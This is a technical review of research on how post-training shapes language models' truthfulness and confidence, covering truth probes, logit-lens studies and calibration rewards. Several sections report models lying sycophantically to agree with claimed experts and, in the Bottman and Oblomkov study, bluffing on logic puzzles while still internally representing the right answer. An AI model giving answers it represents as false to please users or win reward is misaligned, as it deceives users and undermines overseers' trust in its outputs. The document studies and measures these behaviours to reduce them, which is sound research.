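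Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its index is 60 − 30 = 30, but it declined only 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. Another model gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. Its index is only 10, but it declined 50 of the 70 questions it didn't get right, or 71%. The first model is more useful overall, but the second is better at withholding answers it would get wrong, which may matter more to a user who asks about an obscure church.

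Frontier models combine all four stages, so none of these figures isolates the effect of RLVR. A developer who compares checkpoints from before and after the stage should test both with and without web access, and measure how accurately the later one answers questions that the earlier one declined. If that accuracy is low, the stage has mainly taught the model to guess.

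## Whether internal representations of truth change

When post-training changes a model's answer, the model may still represent the old answer as true, or it may now represent the new one as true. The marketplace experiment pointed to the first possibility, because the assistant's multiple-choice answers still mostly matched the facts after RLHF. But the same training can affect those answers too, since they are also output. Linear probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, provide more independent evidence.

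Suppose a base model represents the 1820s as the true date of a church, and after post-training it answers "the 1840s". A researcher can fit one probe to the base model's activations on a set of known facts and a second to the post-trained model's. Applying both to the post-trained model's activations for "The church dates from the 1820s" separates three possibilities:

| What training changed | Base model's probe | Newly fitted probe |
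|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | True | True |
| How the model represents truth | Unreliable | True |
| Which date the model represents as true | False | False |

If the new probe fails even on the known facts, the model either no longer separates true from false statements or separates them in a way that a linear probe can't detect. Many studies use only one of the two probes, which isn't always enough to distinguish these cases.

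### Why predicting text favours tracking truth

The pretraining loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so it isn't obvious why a base model should have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. People who write that the moon landing was a hoax are more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

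They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false". If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have the label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. The support is indirect, because the label marks events that the article itself presents as not having happened, so it would apply to the strike in an accurate report that a strike did not take place.

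To study the idea without the complications of real text, they built a task from four-token sequences. Each sequence has a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the sequences and random in the rest, so whether the first attribute is correct indicates whether the second will be.

A model that ignores the first pair does best by always giving the memorised attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first pair can give it almost 100% after a correct pair and spread its probability over all the attributes after a wrong one. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on the last token by:

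Saving = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln (1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the sequences are correct. It falls to 0.056 when 99% are correct, but even this small saving favors learning to separate true from false.

### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on this task with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% of the sequences correct. Within the first 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and completed more than 99% of the correct sequences properly. But it gave the memorised attribute just as high a probability after a wrong first pair, so it wasn't yet using the information in that pair.

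A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a wrong first pair. It makes sense that these changes came after memorisation, because a model can't distinguish "France, Rome" from a correct pair until it has learned that Paris normally follows France.

In the trained model, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute pointed in roughly opposite directions. The model averaged the two, so a correct pair largely cancelled out and a wrong pair left a larger remainder. A normalisation step then rescaled the averaged vector to a standard length. After a correct pair, the vector contained little besides the signal for the next attribute, so rescaling amplified that signal and made the prediction more confident. After a wrong pair, the remainder took up much of the length, which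 weakened the prediction. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after the rescaling.

The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained small models on pairs of English sentences. They also looked for these phases in Pythia 6.9B, an openly released model with many saved checkpoints. They tested it on short passages of factual statements, where the statements before the final one were either all true or all false. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the end of the passage when the earlier statements were false.

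| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Added entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Pythia started to separate true from false passages while it was still learning most of the facts, so the phases overlapped. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the separation in this model. The Pythia results therefore support the mechanism from the small model less well than they support the general idea that separating true from false helps prediction.

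A test on Llama 3 8B suggests that pretrained models use their internal distinction between true and false statements. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When researchers shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model's output depends on the pattern, which is one of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions for calling it a belief. The test covered only one type of fact.

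In this theory, the "true" attribute is just the one that usually follows a given subject in the training data. If most texts repeat a misconception, the theory predicts that a model trained on them will represent it as true. The theory also assumes that each subject has one dominant attribute, so it makes no clear prediction when sources split 60/40 over a date.

### Probes that still work after post-training

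In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the truth direction persists after post-training. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Meta's finished instruct model and with the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. The last two were trained separately from the same base model, so the comparison doesn't follow one model through successive stages.

They collected six sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India". For each set, they computed a truth direction from the other five and measured how often it classified that set's statements correctly. The table gives the accuracy of each model's own probe and of the base model's probe on the post-trained models' activations.

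| Statements | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animals | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
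| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did better than the post-trained model's own probe in eight of the twelve comparisons and was never more than 2.3 points worse. On city statements, it scored higher on the instruct model (95.9%) than on the base model it came from (81.1%). Post-training seems to have preserved the probe's direction and, at least for cities, moved true and false statements further apart along it.

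The base model's truth direction also affected the answers of post-trained models. Du and colleagues asked the models to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", then added or subtracted the truth direction to reverse the label. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.90 on the instruct model for city statements, and the instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on all six sets of statements. Results were similar for Mistral 7B, although the researchers left out its SFT version because it did no better than guessing on these statements.

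Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with the direction that makes a model refuse a request, and this time they found a difference between the base and instruct models. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request they tried, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training had changed how the model represents refusal far more than how it represents truth. Because the method can detect such a change, its failure to find differences for truth is more convincing.

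They also copied activations between models to test whether one model could use another's representation of a fact. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Post-trained models therefore keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones that the base model can't use.

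These findings don't explain why post-trained models are overconfident. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so the difference in confidence must come from something else.

### Probes that fail when the user has an opinion

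The experiments by Du and colleagues gave the model no reason to say something false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) added one in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They first asked a model science and mathematics questions to find its usual answers. They then asked again, with a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and gave their own answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, the researchers counted it as sycophantic lying. They paired each such case with one in which the same user favoured a different option and the model kept its original answer.

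They also wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. On the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but hardly detected sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

Base models did better. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth, without the ethical one, detected sycophantic lying with these AUROCs:

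| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Qwen models showed the same pattern. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage was responsible. The change in activations could also be a result of the sycophancy rather than its cause.

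The chat model's activations still contained information about whether statements were true. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic ones, worked about as well on each kind as a probe trained only on that kind. The old probe became less reliable but a new one worked, as expected if the representation had changed.

Another explanation is that the user persuaded the model, since a claimed PhD is evidence for the user's answer. If the chat model now represents that answer as true, an ordinary truth probe will classify it as true, and the researchers will record a missed lie. The joint probe's success doesn't rule this out, because a probe trained on examples of a model adopting the user's answer could learn to detect the switch, whether or not the model represents its new answer as false. Repeating the test with a user whose opinion carries no weight,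 such as one known to be usually wrong, would help distinguish lying from persuasion.

### Reading a direction and using it

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found affect a model's output. For 1,024 factual questions, they paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the activations of Llama 8B and measured how this changed the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one.

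Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more. These effects were all small, and were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer.

One reason may be that the general direction combines factual truth with sycophancy, while these questions tested only factual recall. The direction may also be a sum of narrower ones, only some of which the model uses. Either way, a probe that detects falsehoods in many settings may not be a good tool for making a model more truthful. The successful steering experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues and by Du and colleagues used directions from simple factual statements and tested them on similar statements.

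Researchers often compare two probes by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between their directions. A 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of them, so the rest mostly add noise to the angle. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity of two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Du and colleagues' tests of one model's probe on another are therefore stronger evidence than the high cosine similarities they report between truth directions.

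### Same direction, different influences

The studies by Du and by Ying can both be right. A model can keep its truth direction for simple facts while post-training changes what happens when a user, a role or an instruction is involved. Statements like "The city of Kozhikode is in India" test only the direction for simple facts, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it will detect a false answer given under pressure.

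*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) gives a more detailed example, using checkpoints from the base model, SFT, DPO and the end of training. The models fact-checked claims after being told the job of the person who posted them. Probes could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage, and the direction that represented the poster's status stayed largely the same.

The status direction's relationship to truth changed at SFT. In the base model's deeper layers, the direction pointed partly away from "false" (a cosine of −0.24), and the model's verdicts slightly favored these posters. After SFT, this link had disappeared and the verdicts went slightly against them. The effect on verdicts was only about 0.01 in either direction and stayed about that size through the later stages, but the internal push against these posters grew from 0.005 after SFT to 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 in the final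 model.

A similar change could affect the church example. Post-training might leave a model's direction for historical facts intact but give the user's remark about the 1840s more influence on where the claim falls along that direction. A probe would then correctly show that the model represents the 1840s claim as true. The fault would be in how the model formed that belief, so training it to report its beliefs more honestly wouldn't help.

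### When the right answer isn't there

Some wrong answers involve no hidden knowledge of the correct answer. Huang and colleagues examined confident errors with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer's activations to rank the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

In both base and tuned models, the eventual answer became the top-ranked token and stayed there only in about the last 15% of the layers. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, this happened on average at layer 28.4 for the tuned model's confident errors and at layer 27.9 for the base model's. Until then, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Within about three layers, the gap between their scores grew to more than 4, which makes the first token over 50 times as likely as the second. The pattern was almost the same for right answers, so the layer at which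 the answer becomes fixed can't be used to tell whether it is wrong.

If the model had known the right answer and suppressed it, that answer should often have ranked near the top. Its first token ranked first in only 3.8% of the tuned model's confident errors and 4.1% of the base model's, compared with 94.4% of confident right answers. These low figures follow partly from the selection, since another token must normally come first for the answer to be wrong. Lower ranks are more informative, and they depend heavily on how well known the subject is:

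| Tuned model and questions | Right answer in top 5 | Outside top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PopQA (more obscure) | 20.9% | 34.7% | 42 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA (better known) | 46.1% | 8.3% | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 28.1% | 19.0% | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 55.8% | 6.3% | 5 |

For obscure subjects, the right answer usually wasn't among the serious candidates, but for better-known ones it often was, so the model had probably stored something about it. But when Huang and colleagues resampled 1,000 confident errors at a moderate level of randomness, the right answer appeared in only about 7% of Mistral's attempts and 6% of Qwen's.

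The logit lens can miss information that an inner layer stores in a different form from the one the final layer uses. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The probes reached AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.81 in the middle layers, which shows that the activations there contain a useful amount of information about the answer's reliability. Huang and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the activations don't contain a hidden right answer, but the probes didn't test that.

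A model can contain evidence that its answer is doubtful without containing the right answer, just as a person can guess a date and know it is a guess. Part of the signal may also reflect how obscure the subject is, since questions about obscure subjects are harder. Even so, the signal survived preference optimisation. In layer 24 of Mistral 7B, its AUROC was 0.78 in the comparison checkpoint and 0.79 after ten passes of DPO, although that training had made the model's output more confident and less accurate.

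Making a model more honest can't produce a date for an obscure church if the model never learned one. The model could still answer "I'm not sure", because it retains information about its own reliability.

### Probes during RLVR

Few studies have applied probes to RLVR checkpoints, and most of those concern arithmetic, logic or information in the prompt rather than facts about the world.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied OLMo 2 1B at 13 checkpoints of RLVR training on school mathematics. They took problems the model had solved, planted an error in an early step of the solution (for example, by adding 3 to a number), and let the model write the rest. At each checkpoint, they trained a new probe to detect the error from the model's activations at a later step that depended on the altered one.

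Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend. The result was the same for two other kinds of error. To check that the method could detect changes, the researchers trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the reasoning steps. RLVR had therefore changed the activations mainly where the model gives its answer.

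The model's behaviour changed so little that there may have been no larger internal change to find. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study would have missed any earlier change. Each checkpoint had its own probe, so the steady scores show that information about errors remained available, but not that the model kept representing it in the same way.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B at all four training stages to see how well it keeps track of information given earlier in the prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after SFT, then hardly changed after DPO and RLVR. Failures to recall the information fell from 194 out of 400 in the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

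The same study followed an OLMo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 steps, its recall on one version of the task fell from 59% to 51%, but new probes showed no detectable decline, so the information was apparently still there. The study notes that the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

The most direct evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained models with rewards that taught them to bluff. In their logic puzzles, a model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a conclusion follows. Each puzzle whose conclusion follows is paired with one whose conclusion doesn't. The two differ by a single term in one rule, so a probe can't tell them apart by length or number of rules. Training rewarded the model for answering that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof, and in some runs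 the model ended up giving that answer to nearly every puzzle.

Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe before this training. On the puzzles with proofs two levels deep, the probe could still decode the correct answer from the model's activations after the model had stopped giving it. The training had changed the model's reported answers without erasing its representation of the correct ones.

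The result may not hold for factual questions, because a model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle from the prompt but has to remember when a church was built. A developer could test this by fitting a probe to factual statements at the checkpoint just before RLVR, then applying it to the later checkpoint's activations on questions that only the earlier one answered correctly. If the old probe still classifies the right answer as true, RLVR has probably changed only what the model says. If it doesn't, a probe fitted to the later checkpoint can help show whether the model now represents truth differently or represents the wrong answer as true.

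## Training objectives that reward calibrated answers

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt, and preference optimisation can turn a mild preference into near certainty. Researchers have tried to repair both problems by changing what training rewards. Their methods need different data and would produce different replies in the 60/40 case:

| Change to training | What it needs | Likely reply about the church | Main drawback |
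|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for wrong answers | An answer key and a threshold | "The 1820s" or "I don't know", depending on the threshold | Withholds some right answers |
| Reward accurate stated confidence | An answer key | "The 1820s, 60% sure" | Sometimes lowers accuracy |
| Reward the answer and the confidence separately | An answer key | "The 1820s, 60% sure" | More complicated training |
| Cap the margin in DPO | Preference pairs | "The 1820s", with token confidence still too high | Little effect in short training runs |
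| Reward an honest report after the answer | A judge model | Any answer, then a report that may mention the doubt | The answer itself can still mislead |

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to the instructions for each test question. The model should answer only if it is more confident than *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average:

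*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. In the 60/40 case, the best response therefore changes between thresholds of 50% and 75%:

| Threshold | Charge for a wrong answer | Average score for answer A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

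(The paper's text gives the charge at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people and some hallucination tests already deduct points for mistakes, but it is unusual to state the confidence threshold in the question, as is done here. When the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer may score best under one penalty, while a model that usually answers scores best under another. Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. An evaluator can also learn something about the model's confidence without asking for a number, since a model that answers at 50% and declines at 75% is treating its answer as between 50% and 75% likely to be correct.

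Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for benchmarks, especially those on which developers already compete. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed could give any credit for "I don't know". A developer can also use the same scores as a training reward.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering is better on average than declining only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A refusal can also score above its group's average, which is impossible under a right-or-wrong reward. Suppose a group contains nine refusals and one guess with a 10% chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, it gets an advantage of −3 and each refusal gets +0.33. If it is right, the signs reverse. The guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so on balance training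 makes refusals more common.

These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, which it answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
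| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

SFT and TruthRL produced about the same number of refusals, but TruthRL's were much better targeted. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL reduced right answers by 5.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 42.8. If the two models otherwise gave the same answers, only about 12% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been right. The same calculation gives about 21% when the models could read retrieved documents. Both figures are far below 50%, the point above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing.

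The trained model still answered too often on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong when given no documents, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

TruthRL also does little for a user who asks about the church. Answer A earns 0.2 on average, which is more than declining earns, so the reward favours a flat "the 1820s". A higher penalty for wrong answers would favour "I don't know", but the user wouldn't learn from either reply that the odds are 60/40.

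### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can have the model state its confidence and score that number as well as the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It takes the usual RLVR reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and subtracts the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

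For an answer with a probability *p* of being right and a stated confidence *q*, the average reward simplifies to:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when the model states the true probability, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Stating answer A at 60% earns 0.36, while stating it at 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Answer B earns at most 0.16. The model therefore cannot increase its reward by choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to get right. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

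Since *p*² is never negative, this reward doesn't encourage refusals. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know would score best by naming a date and stating a confidence of 0.3%. The developer or user can then decide which answers are too doubtful to show.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't work here. It would give a right answer 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one ln(1 − *q*). The table compares the average rewards when the model states its confidence honestly.

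| Answer | Chance of being right | With the Brier penalty | With the logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date the model knows is wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B, the 1840s | 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| A, the 1820s | 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| A well-documented date | 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, a model could deliberately give a wrong date for the church, such as 1066, state 0% confidence and get a higher reward than it would for its best guess. The best guess gets the higher reward only when the model is more than about 65% sure of it. Giving correctness more weight reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even at ten times the weight, a deliberate error would beat an answer with a 0.01% chance of being right. With a bounded score such as Brier's, a large enough weight on correctness always gives the best answer the highest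 reward.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several accompanying paragraphs. They had removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, so the amount of evidence varied from question to question. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
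|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR and gave much better confidence estimates, including in subjects it hadn't been trained on. Its estimates were also better than those of a second model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. After training on mathematics problems, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for the RLVR model.

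The comparison with RLVR slightly overstates RLCR's advantage, because RLVR never rewarded the confidence that the model was asked to state. The RLVR model's token probabilities were much more informative than its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, they had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. For familiar questions, a developer with access to those probabilities might get similar results by rescaling them. On the other six datasets, their AUROC was only 0.60, so RLCR had a clearer advantage.

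A model can also give several answers, each with its own confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR in this way, so the ideal reply about the church would be "the 1820s, 60%; the 1840s, 40%". On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be right, the extended model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in a list of three. Sampling three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model gave 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a user who wants one best answer may be worse off.

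### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like RLCR's put accuracy and calibration in conflict. If a model's more confident responses are also more often correct, making correct responses more likely raises its average confidence. When the model is already overconfident, the calibration part of the reward pushes that confidence down.

This conflict has more to do with how training proceeds than with its goal. The best possible model under RLCR gives the most likely answer with the right confidence, so it sacrifices neither accuracy nor calibration. The argument also treats accuracy as fixed, although a model that becomes more accurate also becomes less overconfident.

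Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO) rewards different parts of a response separately. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get credit only for being right, and the confidence tokens only for being accurate. Under RLCR, by contrast, inaccurate confidence reduces the credit for every token, even when the solution is sound.

Besides checking whether each answer was right, DCPO gives the confidence tokens feedback based on the share of right answers in the group, which is a less noisy guide to how hard the question is. If six of ten attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, 60% is a sensible confidence. The group average helps less once a model gives the same answer every time. A model that always dates churches to the 1820s will have a group average of either 100% or 0% for each church, so it can learn a confidence such as 60%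 only from many churches.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched ordinary GRPO and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. Two later papers, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also compared RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward. Together with the original experiment, they give a less consistent picture of its cost:

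| Test | Model and subject | Accuracy with RLVR | Accuracy with RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |

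The change in accuracy ranges from a seven-point loss to a gain, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the details of training. Wang and colleagues also tested DCPO and found it slightly less accurate than RLCR on mathematics (64.7%) and no better in other subjects. The case for separate rewards is therefore plausible but unsettled.

### Self-knowledge or a learned average?

Since a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its overall accuracy, training that rewards calibration might teach it only this average.

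The HotpotQA results suggest that much of RLCR's improvement could come from stating its average accuracy for every answer. RLVR's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.37, and RLCR's had 0.21. Stating RLCR's average accuracy of 62.1% every time would have scored 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. More than four-fifths of the improvement was therefore possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rest of the improvement and the AUROC of 0.69 show that the model had learned something about individual answers.

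Wang and colleagues explain why the average is easier to learn. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. All three models nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model tries. Suppose a model states 95% for the church in 99 replies out of 100 and 60% in the other. A group of ten replies has only about a one-in-ten chance of including 60%. The average push toward 60% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

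After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues added a round of SFT, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning so that the model would start with a wider range of confidence values. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own result. If 60% of the responses were right, the target would be 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one, which still averages 60% across all the responses. They balanced the training data so that low targets appeared as often as high ones. They trained the model on the confidence targets for all the responses, but on the reasoning from only the right ones.

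| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics AUROC | ECE | Other subjects AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC in both columns, so it taught the model more than its average accuracy. The paper's training curves show no such rise, so its account of RLCR is somewhat more negative than its final results. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR improved the results in every column and slightly raised accuracy. But CalibSFT by itself made the model worse at recognising its mistakes in other subjects. This fits the earlier finding by Yax and colleagues that what a model learns about its own accuracy transfers poorly to unfamiliar questions. It is also a reason to test later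 SFT repairs, like the one by Xie and colleagues, outside their training subjects.

Lee and Lee try to tie confidence to the reasoning that produced the answer. Their model gives one confidence score for its reasoning and another for its answer. Training adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. A right answer loses points if the two scores differ, and a wrong answer loses points for high confidence in the reasoning. On mathematics, this raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.76 with RLCR to 0.83. In other subjects, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

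The same method worked less well on the older Qwen2.5 7B. Outside mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.50 after RLVR to 0.16, but raised AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.54. The model became far less overconfident, but its confidence still barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, as would happen if it had learned to report its average accuracy for every question.

The extra penalties also change which stated confidence gets the highest expected reward. If both had the same weight as the Brier penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 48%. Smaller weights would produce a smaller bias. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from a general push toward lower stated confidence, which helps an overconfident model but would make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

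### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards require an answer key during training, but many questions people ask, such as whether a medieval charter is genuine or whether a business plan will work, have none.

Calibration seems to transfer only partly to new subjects. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other six datasets, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues, ECE was about twice as high outside mathematics as within it. All of these test sets had answer keys, which evaluators need to calculate calibration, so it is still unknown whether the training helps on questions that nobody can yet settle. Forecasts would make a good test because the model has to state its confidence before the answer exists, and the evaluator can score it later.

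Another risk is that the answer key is wrong. These rewards train the model's confidence to match the key, so if the key repeats a popular misconception, the model will learn to state it with high confidence.

### Capping the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues attribute overconfidence in direct preference optimisation (DPO) to margins that can grow without limit. Their fix, which doesn't require known correct answers, stops rewarding a preference pair once β times the margin reaches a cap. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model has no uncertainty about how to respond, and falls toward 1.4 as uncertainty increases.

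These are the results of their ten-pass experiment on Mistral 7B, with confident errors again meaning wrong answers at 95% token confidence or more.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | With the cap | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
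| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

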